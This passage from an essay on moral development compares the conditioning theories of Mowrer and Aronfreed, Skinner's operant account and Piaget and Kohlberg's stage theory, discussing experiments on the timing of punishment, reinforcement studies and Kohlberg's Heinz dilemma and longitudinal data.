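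Eysenck also accepted the rather strange implication that if a child's parents are thieves, easy conditioning should make him a better thief. Raine and Peter Venables tested this with 101 schoolboys. Antisocial boys from higher social classes conditioned poorly, while those from lower classes conditioned well, as Eysenck had predicted. But they used social class as a stand-in for a home that teaches crime, and Raine concedes that it is "at best an indirect measure".

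I expect a child with weak fear reactions to care less about punishment, whether or not his conscience consists of learned fears. The correlations therefore fit Eysenck's theory, but we can't use them to determine what conscience is.

### Why a few seconds should matter

Mowrer's theory predicts that fear will attach most strongly to whatever the child is perceiving when the punishment arrives, and less strongly to what he perceived earlier. Solomon cites experiments with runways, levers and two-compartment boxes in which punishment suppressed an act less the longer it was delayed.

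Suppose, using invented figures, that a slap attaches 100 units of fear to what the boy senses at that moment, and half as much for every five seconds further back. Suppose also that it takes 30 units to outweigh the truck's attraction. If the mother slaps him as he starts to reach, reaching gets the full 100 units, and next time he stops. If she slaps him after he has played for fifteen seconds, reaching gets only 12.5 units (100 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 ÷ 2), and next time he takes the truck. His fear then reaches 100 units only after fifteen seconds of play, too late to keep him from taking it.

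Punishment at the start of an act should produce restraint, and punishment afterward should produce guilt without much restraint. This would help explain why guilt and conduct often don't go together. Severity should matter too. On these figures, a late slap would have to be at least 2.4 times as hard (30 ÷ 12.5) to keep the boy from reaching.

Watson had reached part of this conclusion by common sense. Church quotes him calling it "ridiculous" to expect an evening licking for that morning's bad behavior to prevent more of it. What follows the punishment also matters. Solomon describes cats that ate less, or even starved, after experimenters shocked them while they were eating. When the shock came first and signaled that food was available, cats started eating within five seconds. He suspected that an animal could learn to seek out punishment if a reward quickly followed it. If so, a parent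 who slaps a child and then cuddles him might teach him to seek out slaps.

Mowrer soon became dissatisfied with his theory that guilt is delayed fear, which implied that a guilty person needed only to lose his fear. According to Gondra, Mowrer argued in his 1950s writings on psychotherapy that guilt can itself cause anxiety, and he criticized therapists for missing this. He later recommended confession and restitution.

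### Puppies, toys and a loud noise

After preliminary work with puppies and horsemeat, Solomon and his colleagues tested the timing of punishment in a study published in 1968. They offered hungry puppies a choice between dry pellets and horsemeat, which the puppies preferred. The experimenter swatted some puppies with a rolled newspaper as soon as they touched the meat, and others five or fifteen seconds after they began eating it. All three groups learned to leave the meat alone while the experimenter was present.

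When the experimenter left the puppies alone with the forbidden food, those he had swatted at once held out for days longer than those he had swatted after fifteen seconds. The late-swatted puppies seemed more distressed about giving in, a reaction that looks something like guilt. Both differences fit the prediction.

The experiment is flawed because late punishment comes with more reward, a problem that is hard to avoid in any study of this kind. A puppy swatted after fifteen seconds has had fifteen seconds of horsemeat, while one swatted at once has had almost none. The extra food alone might make a puppy quicker to give in.

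In a 1965 study, Justin Aronfreed and Arthur Reber tested whether the timing of a reprimand affected how schoolboys behaved when left alone. The experimenter repeatedly showed a boy two toys, one attractive and one dull, and asked him to pick one up and talk about it. Whenever the boy chose the attractive toy, the experimenter said "no" and told him it was for older boys. Some boys heard this as they reached for the toy, and others only after they had picked it up. The experimenter then made an excuse to leave each boy alone with another attractive toy and another dull one. Most of the boys who had been corrected as they reached left the attractive toy alone, while most of those corrected later picked it up.

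The flaw in the puppy experiment matters less here, because holding a toy for a moment is a much smaller reward than a mouthful of meat. But the boys had only been told off, and a few minutes alone in a schoolroom is a modest test of conscience. As part of the punishment, both groups also heard that the attractive toys were for older boys, and any of them could have worked out that the new one was too. The rule can't explain the difference between the groups, but it makes the procedure less like swatting a puppy than it first appears.

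Ross Parke and Richard Walters (1967) varied both the severity and the timing of punishment in *Some factors influencing the efficacy of punishment training for inducing response inhibition*. When boys chose certain toys, they were punished with an unpleasant noise, which was louder for some than for others. Boys who had heard the louder noise were better at resisting the toys when left alone with them afterward, as were boys who had heard the noise earlier in the act. By then, the theory had correctly predicted the direction of two effects in children, which Watson's version had never done.

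### A reason for the rule

In 1969 Parke published an experiment that varied four things at once: the timing of the noise, its loudness, how friendly the adult had been beforehand, and whether the adult gave a reason for the rule. The adult told some boys little more than not to touch certain toys. Other boys also heard that the toys might break and that the adult had no others like them.

When the boys were given no reason, early or loud punishment again worked better. When they were given one, they resisted better overall, and timing and loudness mattered much less. A late punishment, which should have left a boy free to reach without much fear, restrained him nearly as well as an early one. In J. A. Cheyne's experiments, too, giving children a rule or reason changed how punishment worked.

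A stimulus-response theorist would first treat the reason as another conditioned stimulus, as Skinner treats "No, no!" This works for "no", which a child has often heard just before a slap, but it works badly for "I don't have any others like them", which the boy may never have heard and which no one has paired with anything painful. He can act on the sentence the first time he hears it. He would presumably act the same way if the adult said "these are the only ones I've got", which sounds quite different, and differently if the adult said "I have plenty of others", which sounds rather similar. The effect depends on what the words mean, and the theory explained very little about how a child gets from words to meaning.

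Even if the sentence frightened the boy, that would not explain why timing stopped mattering. The noise still came just as long after he reached, so on the invented figures, the punishment should still attach only 12.5 units of fear to reaching.

The finding also has a more ordinary explanation. A child who is given a reason knows more clearly which toys are off limits and may infer that the adult is serious. Boys who get no reason have to work out the rule from the noise, and an early noise may simply make the rule easier to spot. If so, we learn little about morality from Parke's experiment. This explanation is no better for Mowrer's account, though, because timing would then matter as information about a rule and would have no special connection with fear.

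Aronfreed tried to explain the result within the theory. In *Conduct and Conscience* (1968) he argued that anxiety can attach to a child's mental representation of an act, including the intention to do it, as well as to the sensations of doing it. If an adult punishes late but talks about how the act began, the child thinks of that beginning while being punished, and anxiety can attach to it as though the punishment had come early. He supported this with a version of the toy experiment in which boys were punished well after picking up a toy and told that they should not have *wanted* to pick it up. They later resisted temptation better than boys punished equally late without this explanation.

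This revision is ingenious and may well be true of some children. It also explains how a parent who finds a broken lamp an hour later can teach a child anything, which Mowrer's version leaves unclear. But it makes the theory much harder to test. An experimenter who can time a slap to the second has no way to time the boy's thoughts, and he has to assume that the boy understood the explanation and pictured the right part of what he had done.

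Researchers can test whether a reason for a prohibition works by attaching fear to an intention if they measure fear directly. Cheyne (1971), in *Some parameters of punishment affecting resistance to deviation*, studied boys' heart rates as well as how far a prohibition generalized. If the fear account is right, a boy who has heard the reason should show some sign of fear when he is tempted, and boys who show more fear should resist better. If a boy holds back calmly because he doesn't want to break someone's only toy, learned anxiety does not explain his restraint.

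Another test is how a child generalizes a prohibition. Suppose an adult tells a boy not to touch a glass truck because it might break, then leaves him with an identical-looking steel truck and a glass bird. He should avoid the steel truck if he has learned to fear the glass one's appearance, and the bird if he has understood the reason. Aronfreed could reply that the fear had attached to the idea of fragile things. He would then need to explain how the boy acquired that idea and recognized that it applied to the bird, and conditioned anxiety can't explain either.

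## Skinner's operant account of moral conduct, 1948 to 1971

Mowrer and Aronfreed attributed the boy's restraint to fear of taking the truck, so they had trouble explaining a boy who calmly left it alone. Skinner had less trouble because he treated fear as a by-product of punishment and looked for the causes of restraint in the consequences of the boy's earlier acts. He developed his view of morality over more than twenty years in a utopian novel, *Walden Two* (1948); a textbook, *Science and Human Behavior* (1953); and a best-selling argument for designing cultures deliberately, *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971).

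### What "good" and "ought" mean

"Good things are positive reinforcers," Skinner wrote (reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 6*, 2021). Food is good to a hungry child in the sense that he will repeat whatever got him fed. But according to Skinner, a group usually calls an act good or right if it reinforces the other members, and bad or wrong if it is aversive to them. When a boy snatches his sister's truck, the act reinforces him but is aversive to her, so she and their parents call it bad. The words "good" and "bad" then become rewards and punishments themselves.

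Skinner admitted that this control puts the boy at a disadvantage, at least for a time. The boy is better off in the long run because the same practices stop everyone else from snatching his trucks. He also admitted that groups classify acts badly. They may go on condemning an act that no longer bothers anyone, or condemn one only because it once happened to come just before something unpleasant.

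Skinner translated "ought" statements into factual claims. "You ought to take an umbrella" becomes the claims that keeping dry reinforces you, that an umbrella keeps you dry in the rain, and that it is going to rain. "You ought to love your neighbor" becomes the claims that other people's approval reinforces you and that your group approves of loving one's neighbor. Scientists can check each of these claims. Skinner added that people more often use the moral "ought" as a concealed command, which makes the listener uncomfortable until he obeys.

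Skinner's translation works well for advice to carry an umbrella, since a person who enjoys getting wet doesn't need one, but less well for the command to love one's neighbor. The first claim in the translation of that command is false of a child who doesn't care about approval, yet most people would say that he ought to be kind anyway. Skinner could reply that they are only repeating the command more firmly.

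### Self-control, rules and private speech

In Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, Frazier, the community's founder, explains how its teachers train young children to resist temptation. They give each child a lollipop dipped in powdered sugar, so that a single lick will show, and say that he may eat it later if he hasn't licked it. Then they hide the lollipops, ask the children to notice that waiting has become easier, and start a game. The procedure is close to the shelf test, but it uses sugar instead of a video camera to show whether a child gave in. Skinner had no such data on real children.

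The textbook version defines self-control as behavior that changes the causes of one's other behavior. A person needs it when the same act has both pleasant and unpleasant consequences. Hiding the lollipop is a response that makes another response, licking it, less likely. Skinner collected everyday examples, such as clapping a hand over one's mouth to avoid laughing. He also borrowed one from H. G. Wells, whose Mr. Polly takes a walking trip and mails all but one pound of his money to a village farther along the route. When he gets there, he takes out another pound and mails the rest ahead. This keeps him from spending the rest between villages, even if he has little willpower.

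On Skinner's account, a child hides a lollipop because past punishment has made the first steps toward licking it unpleasant, and hiding it brings relief. This is nearly Mowrer's explanation without the word "fear". The group also praises self-control directly. In a passage quoted in RE:Online's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner calls conscience a "controlling self" that is "of social origin" and generally represents the interests of others.

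Skinner was cautious about self-reward, which many people would consider the obvious way to train oneself. A man who denies himself all company until he finishes a job could drop the job at any moment and go out, so the promised reward can't explain why he keeps working. Skinner suspected that the man keeps working because other people had disapproved when he indulged himself before the work was done.

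Skinner treats rules similarly. To him a command is a threat that also specifies how to escape it, and a person can give himself one, as when he mutters "Get up" on a cold morning. A resolution works at first because the people who heard it will disapprove if he breaks it. Later his own behavior may cause the discomfort that their disapproval once did, so that the resolution holds "even in the absence of other people". In the 1960s, Skinner began to distinguish rule-governed behavior from behavior that consequences have shaped directly. For example, a boy who has never broken a glass truck may leave one alone because heeding adults' warnings has had good results before.

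Skinner's account fits the behavior of the boys in Parke's experiment better than Mowrer's theory does, because it allows a reason to influence a child the first time he hears it. But the child still has to understand the sentence, and Noam Chomsky had attacked Skinner's account of language in a famous 1959 review.

Skinner proposed an explanation of how children learn to talk about feelings that nobody else can observe. Parents can't see a toothache, so they teach "my tooth aches" when the child holds his jaw and cries. A child could learn to say that he feels guilty in the same way, from adults who notice his furtive look. Since the adults have only outward signs to go on, they can't correct his mistakes reliably, and he never becomes a very accurate observer of his own feelings.

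In Skinner's account, thinking is often speech too slight for anyone else to hear, but it can still affect the speaker, who is also a listener. Skinner can therefore say that the thought "she said no" is reinforced because it helps the boy stop, which relieves him. The relief depends on earlier punishment, though, and Skinner himself argued that the effects of punishment wear off. Praise is a more promising basis for good conduct because a mother can keep praising a boy who behaves well, but has no reason to slap him.

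### The boy who shares without being asked

Skinner did not expect children to share without being taught. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11*, he wrote that two young children alone with a few toys are in "almost ideal" conditions for learning selfishness and aggression, because what reinforces one child punishes the other. If a boy with two trucks gave one to his sister unasked, an operant theorist would therefore look for a history of training.

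A mother can't praise her son for sharing until he shares, so she first praises him for letting his sister touch a truck, then only for letting go of it, and then only for holding it out to her. This is shaping, the reinforcement of closer and closer approximations to the desired act.

A parent's praise reinforces a boy's behavior because it has accompanied events that were already reinforcing, which makes it a conditioned reinforcer. "Good boy" means nothing to a newborn, but over the years the words come with food, hugs and games. Because they have accompanied many different reinforcers, they work whether or not he is hungry, and Skinner calls such reinforcers generalized. His sister's smile can also become a conditioned reinforcer if she tends to smile just before she joins in his game.

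Next the mother praises him less often. If she has praised every gift, the first silence is a clear sign that something has changed. But if she has praised only one gift in five, at random, there is about an 11 percent chance (0.8^10) that ten gifts in a row will bring no praise, so even a long silence is weak evidence of a change. Acts reinforced only intermittently do generally last longer once reinforcement stops.

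A child may share in ways that nobody has trained. Operant theorists explain this by generalized imitation, in which a child whom adults have rewarded for copying some acts begins to copy others. Donald Baer and James Sherman demonstrated it in 1964 with a talking puppet that praised young children for copying its nods, mouth movements and nonsense phrases. Several children then began to copy its bar pressing too, although it had never praised them for that. On this account, a boy who has seen his father give away half a dessert may do the same with his own.

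Finally, he has to learn to share without being asked. At first the cue was his mother saying "give her one," but his sister's empty hands were also there each time. If his mother sometimes praises him for sharing when she hasn't asked him to, the empty hands become a sufficient cue.

All these processes have been observed in laboratories, and together they can lead a boy to share without being asked. But unless someone has recorded the boy's history of reinforcement, a theorist can only guess at it. If the boy shares without recent praise, the theorist can suppose that he was praised earlier. If he refuses despite frequent praise, the theorist can suppose that the truck reinforces him more than praise does.

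Skinner's explanation of why praise keeps its power is also thin. He observed that people come to seek approval for its own sake, and that a miser may starve rather than spend his money. Both observations are fair, but they fit badly with his view that conditioned fears fade once the punishment stops. Perhaps praise keeps its power because it is nearly always still followed by some of the rewards that gave it that power.

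### Jelly beans, bubble gum and well-timed praise

In 1956, Nathan Azrin and Ogden Lindsley tested whether reinforcement alone could get children to cooperate. Special Education Today's *Azrin & Lindsley studied whether children learn to cooperate when it is reinforced* describes how they seated pairs of children aged seven to twelve at a table divided by wire mesh. Each child had a stylus and three holes to put it in. If both children put their styli into matching holes within 0.04 seconds of each other, a light flashed and a jelly bean fell into a cup. The experimenter told the children that jelly beans would sometimes appear, but not what produced them, then left the room.

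In the first few minutes, the pairs made about 5.5 matching responses a minute. By the last three minutes of the period, they were making 17.5 a minute. The experimenters then stopped giving jelly beans for fifteen minutes, and the rate fell to about 1.5. When they started giving jelly beans again, the rate returned to 17.5.

Reinforcement clearly controlled this behavior, which did not outlast it. This was a hard test of persistence, because every matching response had earned a jelly bean and the children had no other reason to keep poking sticks into holes. The experiment shows that children can learn to coordinate without instruction, but not that these children became more cooperative in general.

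In two of Azrin and Lindsley's pairs, one child took all the jelly beans until the other refused to go on. Each pair then talked it over, reached an agreement, and went on to cooperate and divide the candy. Azrin and Lindsley had arranged no reward for sharing, so the partners supplied the pressure themselves, much as Skinner thought groups do. But the jelly-bean counts are equally consistent with another explanation, that the cheated child objected to unfair treatment and the other understood why.

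Other experimenters reinforced giving and helping more directly. William Fischer reported in 1963 that preschool children learned to give away marbles faster for bubble gum than for praise, so approval can be a fairly weak reinforcer. In 1968, Betty Hart and her colleagues worked with a single preschool child. According to the Behaviorist Book Club's *Effect of contingent and non-contingent social reinforcement on the cooperative play*, the researchers alternated several times between having an adult praise her only when she shared or helped and having the adult make friendly comments at random times. Only the praise for sharing or helping increased her cooperation, which rules out the idea that she simply needed more attention.

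Both this study and Azrin and Lindsley's depend on the behavior declining when the reward stops. If the child had kept cooperating after the praise ended, the researchers would have had weaker evidence that praise was the cause. So the design that best demonstrates reinforcement is poorly suited to demonstrating internalization, which requires the behavior to continue without reward.

### Solomon against the case for abolishing punishment

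Skinner preferred praise partly because he thought punishment didn't work for long. In *Walden Two*, Frazier claims that punishing an act does not make it rarer in the long run, and his community does not use punishment. By 1953, Skinner had extended this claim even to severe and prolonged punishment. He wrote that the punished behavior eventually returns to the rate it would have had without the punishment. As evidence, he could cite his own experiments with rats and Edward Thorndike's finding that hearing "right" strengthened people's answers but hearing "wrong" did not weaken them.

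Solomon admired the kindness behind this position but called its scientific basis "shabby". Skinner's rats had received only a brief slap. In 1927, Warden and Aylesworth had found that rats learned to discriminate faster and more reliably when shocks followed their errors than when they were only rewarded for correct choices. Solomon also noticed that in most experiments where punished behavior came back, the animal had no other way to get food and had to "take a chance or go hungry". John Whiting and Mowrer had given rats an alternative in 1943. They rewarded the rats for taking one route, then punished them for taking it until they stopped. When a new rewarded route was opened, the rats never took the old one again.

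Skinner had also written that positive reinforcement has "more powerful" effects than the threat of punishment, though they take longer to appear. Solomon replied that nobody had ever had conclusive evidence for this.

Opponents of punishment also argued that it causes neurosis. Solomon found it odd that they thought the same punishment was too weak to change a habit but strong enough to ruin an animal's emotional life. Rats that got food for a correct turn in a maze and a shock for a wrong one were upset early in training, but soon seemed eager to run. Still, Solomon took evidence of harm seriously. When Jules Masserman frightened monkeys with a toy snake while they ate, they developed tics, cried for long periods and sometimes stopped eating. Solomon guessed that the harm came from punishing eating itself, with no signal for when the monkeys were safe.

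Solomon was right that Skinner had generalized too far, but they disagreed less about how punishment works than the argument suggests. Skinner thought its most important effect was to strengthen "doing something else", and Solomon thought its effects lasted best when the animal had something else to do, so either man could have advised the mother to praise the boy for playing with his blocks.

### Can something bad be reinforcing?

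Skinner defined good things as positive reinforcers, which seems to imply that anything that reinforces somebody is good. The philosopher Gilbert Fulmer objected in 1976 with the example of the Roman emperor Caligula, who found other people's suffering reinforcing. "This reinforces him, but it is bad" sounds like a plain statement of fact about Caligula, but it looks like a contradiction under Skinner's definition.

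Skinner could answer that cruelty is good for Caligula and bad for his victims, and that the group calls it bad because it is aversive to nearly everyone else. This answer works for a lone tyrant but much less well for a majority that enjoys persecuting a minority, because most of the group then finds the cruelty reinforcing. Skinner accepted that people who use force to control others may classify it as good. That accurately describes what people have called good, but it gives the minority no way to say that the majority is mistaken.

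Skinner also appealed to delayed consequences. He pointed out that sugar reinforces most people far more than their bodies now require, because the taste for it evolved when sugar was scarce. A reinforcer can therefore be good at first and bad later. This reasoning is harder to apply to a slave who gets enough rewards that he never wants to rebel. Skinner called a system of slavery too well designed to cause revolt "the real threat", and explained that its ultimate consequences are exploitative and hence aversive. But if the slave dies contented, it is hard to see who would find those consequences aversive.

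Skinner's last standard was the survival of the culture. Groups adopt practices by design or accident, and the practices that help a group compete with others or cope with its surroundings tend to last. He conceded that a group might survive only by keeping many of its members enslaved, that survival so far doesn't prove a culture good, and that designers often can't calculate what will help a culture survive. He also denied that anyone needs to choose survival as a value, just as a man who jumps out of the way of a car doesn't first choose life over death.

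In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (extracts reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2021), Skinner wrote that there is "no good reason" why anyone should care whether his culture survives, but that a culture that fails to persuade its members otherwise will be worse off. This position is honest and consistent with the rest of his theory, but it describes what happens to cultures without giving anyone a reason to prefer one. Chomsky, in an essay posted on chomsky.info (1971), asked what objection would remain to narrow controls if cultural survival required them.

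In *Psychological Foundations of Value Theory*, the philosopher William Rottschaefer (1982) defended Skinner's account of value. He argued that critics had confused reinforcement with pleasure and had considered only what reinforces particular people or societies. Behavioral scientists, he said, look for what reinforces the species, and such things reinforce because they help people function well and survive. On this view, nutritious food is good because it keeps the body working, however it tastes, and Caligula's private enjoyment of something doesn't make it good.

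This answers the case of Caligula only by changing the definition. Skinner's own test is whether the act becomes more frequent, and by that test torture reinforced Caligula. The sugar example raises another problem, since sugar reinforces nearly the whole species and people now eat more of it than is good for them. Rottschaefer has to say whether the good is what reinforces people in general, which would make too much candy good, or what helps them function well. If he chooses the latter, we can't settle what is good by experiments on reinforcement, because we would first have to know what counts as functioning well.

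A similar problem arises with children. Skinner can explain how a boy learns to call an act unfair when his family calls it unfair, and why he protests against a rule that puts him at a disadvantage. Skinner has more difficulty explaining why a boy would object to a rule that everyone around him approves of and that gives him the bigger share.

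## Piaget, Kohlberg and the case for stages, 1932 to 1983

Piaget could explain why a boy might object to a rule that gives him the bigger share. He thought that children work out what is fair mainly by dealing with one another, so a boy who can see the game from another player's side will notice when a rule is unfair to that player. For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he studied the rules of marbles, which adults mostly leave alone. Few parents punish a child for breaking them, so fear of adults couldn't easily explain why boys took these rules so seriously.

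### Marbles and broken cups

Piaget asked Swiss boys to teach him the game of marbles and then asked each one to make up a new rule. He asked them whether it would be fair to play that way, whether people had always played as they did now, and who had invented the rules. Kohlberg recounts in *Moral Development* that younger boys said nobody could ever change the rules, which had existed since the beginning of time and came from God, the head of state or their fathers. Older boys accepted a new rule if the other players agreed to it.

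Piaget also told children pairs of stories and asked which child had done worse. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes the best-known pair, in which one boy breaks fifteen cups while trying to help his mother and another breaks one cup while trying to steal cookies. Younger children usually thought the helpful boy was worse because he had broken more cups. Older children were more likely to blame the boy who was trying to steal.

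Piaget explained both results by a change in whom children respect. Children between three and eight think that adults know everything. They also confuse their own viewpoint with other people's and rules with physical laws, so they think rules can't be changed. Piaget called this morality heteronomous, meaning that it comes from someone else. Friends don't have a parent's authority over one another, so children who want to keep playing must find terms that each of them can accept. They come to see rules as agreements among equals, and Piaget thought this autonomous morality developed at about eight to ten. He expected every child to reach it unless held back by unusually coercive adults or a lack of friends. Frequent slapping should therefore delay the development of a conscience in Piaget's theory, although Mowrer thought a well-timed slap helped to build one.

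Later researchers confirmed part of this account. Kohlberg reports that in Western, Asian and aboriginal cultures, older children gave more weight to intentions, recognized that people can disagree about what is right, and stopped equating "wrong" with "punished". But the evidence contradicted Piaget on respect for rules. American children between five and twelve became more flexible about the rules of games, as he expected, but more rigid about moral rules and laws. Children who spent more time with their peers did not advance faster on Piaget's measures. The cup stories were also a poor test, because the well-meaning boy always did more damage. When Sharon Nelson varied motive and damage separately in 1980, even three-year-olds took motives into account.

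Kohlberg and two colleagues ran a small experiment that bears more directly on behaviorism. They told children about a boy who obediently watches his baby brother while his mother is out. When she comes home, she spanks the boy. Most four-year-olds said he had been bad because he got a spanking. By seven, most said he had been good in spite of it. The younger children answered as a conditioning theorist would expect, since spankings and the word "bad" usually go together. But the seven-year-olds had stopped relying on that pairing, even though they had presumably met it more often.

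### Heinz and the druggist

Kohlberg came across Piaget's work as a graduate student at the University of Chicago and suspected that moral thinking continued to develop through adolescence. For his 1958 dissertation he interviewed 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16, from middle- and lower-class families, about a series of moral dilemmas. The most famous concerns Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist has discovered a drug that might save her, but he charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Heinz can borrow only half of that, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

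Kohlberg cared more about a boy's reasons than about whether he said yes or no. Interviewers kept asking why, and raters sorted the reasons into six stages. The answers below paraphrase ones that Crain collected, except at stage 6, where the reasoning is Kohlberg's own and borrows from the philosopher John Rawls.

| Stage | What makes an act right | A reason for or against the theft |
|---|---|---|
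| 1. Punishment and obedience | Powerful people permit it and don't punish it | Stealing is against the law, and Heinz will go to jail |
| 2. Exchange | It serves one's own needs, often through a fair trade | He should steal the drug if he wants his wife alive, but he needn't if he would rather marry someone younger |
| 3. Good relationships | It comes from kind motives and pleases others | Heinz is a good man who loves his wife, and the druggist is greedy |
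| 4. Social order | It respects law and duty | His motives are good, but there would be chaos if everyone with a good motive stole |
| 5. Social contract and rights | It respects basic rights and laws that people could freely agree to | Her life matters more than property, though the judge should still punish him lightly |
| 6. Universal principles | It follows principles of justice that one would want everyone to adopt | The druggist would put life first if he didn't know whether he was going to be himself, Heinz or the wife |

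Kohlberg called stages 1 and 2 preconventional, because the child doesn't yet think as a member of society. Stages 3 and 4 are conventional, and stages 5 and 6 are postconventional, or principled. A boy can support or oppose Heinz's theft at any of the lower stages. One child at stage 1 defended Heinz by saying that he had asked first and hadn't stolen anything big, so nobody would punish him.

In *The Child as a Moral Philosopher*, Kohlberg (1968) follows a boy named Tommy through three stages. At ten, Tommy wanted to save many unimportant people instead of one important person because together they would own more furniture. At thirteen, he discussed whether a doctor should kill a woman in terrible pain who asked to die. He said her husband might object because, although one can get along without a pet, a new wife is "not really the same". At sixteen, he thought that nobody could become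 as attached to a dog as to a member of the family. Tommy had first valued life by the furniture people owned, then by the wife's usefulness to her husband, and finally by the husband's love for her.

Behaviorists had based their account of morality on avoiding punishment and getting rewards, the motives Kohlberg assigned to his two lowest stages. Skinner's explanation of approval would fit well at stage 3. If Kohlberg was right, the behaviorists had described fairly accurately how young children think about morality, but had mistaken that description for an explanation of how people become moral.

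### Five arguments against reinforcement

Kohlberg conceded in *Moral Development* that punishment had "striking effects" on how children behaved soon afterward, and he thought stimulus-response theories might well explain short-term conformity. His arguments against extending these theories to moral development vary a good deal in quality.

The simplest argument against conditioning concerns age. A twelve-year-old has had many more rewards and punishments than a five-year-old, so if conditioning builds a conscience, he should be better at resisting temptation. But experiments had found no clear rise in honesty between the preschool years and adolescence. This is a problem for anyone who thinks of conscience as an accumulation of fears. It is less of a problem for Skinner, who could say that the older child has also learned when cheating is rewarded and when it is safe.

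Researchers had also failed to predict children's consciences from their upbringing. Parenting practices that correlated with honesty in one situation usually didn't in another, and those that correlated with guilt didn't predict conduct. Children who were punished more did not feel more guilt. Neither did children whose parents withdrew their love, although psychologists had expected this to hurt most. In Israeli kibbutzim, nurses, teachers and other children did most of the disciplining, yet children raised there differed little from city children in moral judgment, guilt or conduct.

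This argument also rests on data, but crude measures can hide real effects. Hartshorne and May's tests of honesty correlated with one another at only about 0.2, which would happen if each correlated at about 0.45 with an underlying trait of honesty (0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.2). A parenting practice that correlated at 0.5 with that trait would then correlate at only about 0.22 with a single test (0.5 × 0.45), and a study of fifty families would usually miss it. Kohlberg could fairly say that nobody had found a consistent effect of upbringing, but such studies could not rule one out.

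Kohlberg gave more weight to the order in which children's judgments change. Parents teach their children rules, but it is hard to imagine them teaching a child to think first about punishment, then about favors and then about being nice, each at the right age. Kohlberg reported the same order among boys in the United States, Taiwan, Mexico and Turkey. In *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* (1971), he describes asking boys whether a man should steal food for his starving wife. Many Taiwanese boys said yes, because the man would have to pay for her funeral if she died. In an Atayal aboriginal village, where funerals cost less, boys said that he needed her to cook. The details came from each group's culture, but both groups were calculating what a wife was worth to her husband, which is stage 2 reasoning.

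Kohlberg had data on the order of the stages, but he inferred that nobody teaches it. Children can be taught things in a fixed order, as when schools teach addition before multiplication. Parents may well do the same with moral reasons, by threatening toddlers, bargaining with six-year-olds and appealing to the feelings of ten-year-olds. Kohlberg's best reply came from his student James Rest, who found that young people could understand arguments from stages below their own and often from the stage above, and that they preferred the more advanced ones. A child who was only repeating what adults praised would have no reason to prefer the next stage up. To settle the question, experimenters would have to try teaching children reasons out of order, and several soon did.

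Children also give reasons that they can't have heard from anyone. Kohlberg's example was his own son, who at four stopped eating meat because it was bad to kill animals. His parents argued with him, but he kept it up for six months. When his father read to him about a seal hunt, he said angrily that the only meat he would eat was the hunters'. This is an anecdote about one child, whose father discussed moral philosophy professionally. Skinner could also argue that the parents' attention during six months of argument reinforced the boy's behavior. That would explain why he kept refusing meat, but not his remark about the hunters. To explain the remark, a theorist has to say how a child combines the ideas of killing and retaliation into a conclusion that nobody had praised. Mowrer's theory had similar difficulty explaining the boys in Parke's experiment, who acted on a reason the first time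 they heard it.

Kohlberg's remaining argument was that morality can't be mere conformity, because Socrates and Martin Luther King defied their societies on principle. If conscience means keeping the group's rules when nobody is watching, a guard who faithfully carries out cruel orders has a strong conscience. Skinner could explain such defiance by the approval of a smaller group or by some other reinforcer. But calling it more moral than obedience requires a standard of morality, and Kohlberg took his from Immanuel Kant. He counted a judgment as fully moral if it was impersonal and applied to everyone in the same position.

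This argument rests mainly on a definition. Campbell and Christopher (1996), in *Moral Development Theory*, point out that Kohlberg and his colleagues expected psychologists to accept a list of such assumptions before using the stages. They object that the definition excludes private questions, such as whether one is honest with oneself. It also fits poorly with the view of Aristotle's followers that morality is about living well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, many philosophers were annoyed that Kohlberg's research seemed to prove Kant right and his rivals wrong. Still, under Kohlberg's definition, unlike Skinner's, a persecuted minority can say that the majority is mistaken, though the definition can't establish whether reinforcement produced the people who say so.

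### Twenty years with the same boys

Comparing ten-year-olds with sixteen-year-olds can't show that any particular boy goes through the stages in order, so Kohlberg interviewed his boys again every three or four years. In his 1969 report with Richard Kramer, and in a separate 1973 study by Constance Holstein, most of the young people stayed at the same stage or moved up one, but some seemed to have skipped a stage and others had gone backward. Kohlberg blamed his scoring system, which he thought paid too much attention to people's conclusions and too little to their reasoning, and he rewrote it.

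Anne Colby, Kohlberg and two colleagues published the new results in 1983 as *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment*. Crain explains that they developed the scoring manual on seven of the original boys and then applied it to 51 others, each of whom they had retested at least twice over the twenty years. None of the 51 skipped a stage, and about 6 percent showed signs of regressing. They reasoned at their main stage about two-thirds of the time across nine dilemmas. Four other longitudinal studies had similar results, though two found somewhat more regression, up to 15 percent.

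These results are good evidence for the order of the stages. With three or four years between interviews, a boy who passed quickly through a stage would have appeared to skip it, and none did. The long gaps make regression harder to detect, since a boy could slip back and recover between interviews.

A more serious concern is that Kohlberg changed the scoring because the old version had produced the wrong order. Finding the predicted order is weaker evidence for the theory when it appears only after such a change. The 51 boys were not used to develop the manual, which reduces this problem, and the studies of other samples reduce it further. But 51 American boys are still a small sample for a claim about all human beings.

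Other ways of testing the order have given mixed results. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort statements by moral sophistication, and their rankings supported Kohlberg's order. This is evidence that people recognize some reasons as better than others, but not that they used them in that order as they grew up. In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein gave 234 people the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire in which people rate ready-made considerations about a dilemma, and found no clear ordering of the stages.

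The new scoring also made people look much less advanced. In the graph in Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, which is based on the 1983 data, stages 1 and 2 decline sharply in early adolescence, stage 3 rises and then falls, and stage 4 keeps rising. Under the old system, stage 4 had been the most common stage by sixteen, but under the new one it didn't become dominant until the men were in their twenties or thirties. Stage 5 first appeared in the mid-twenties and never became common. Kohlberg dropped stage 6 from the manual because he had found nobody who reasoned that way consistently and couldn't distinguish it from stage 5 using his dilemmas.

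### From judgment to conduct

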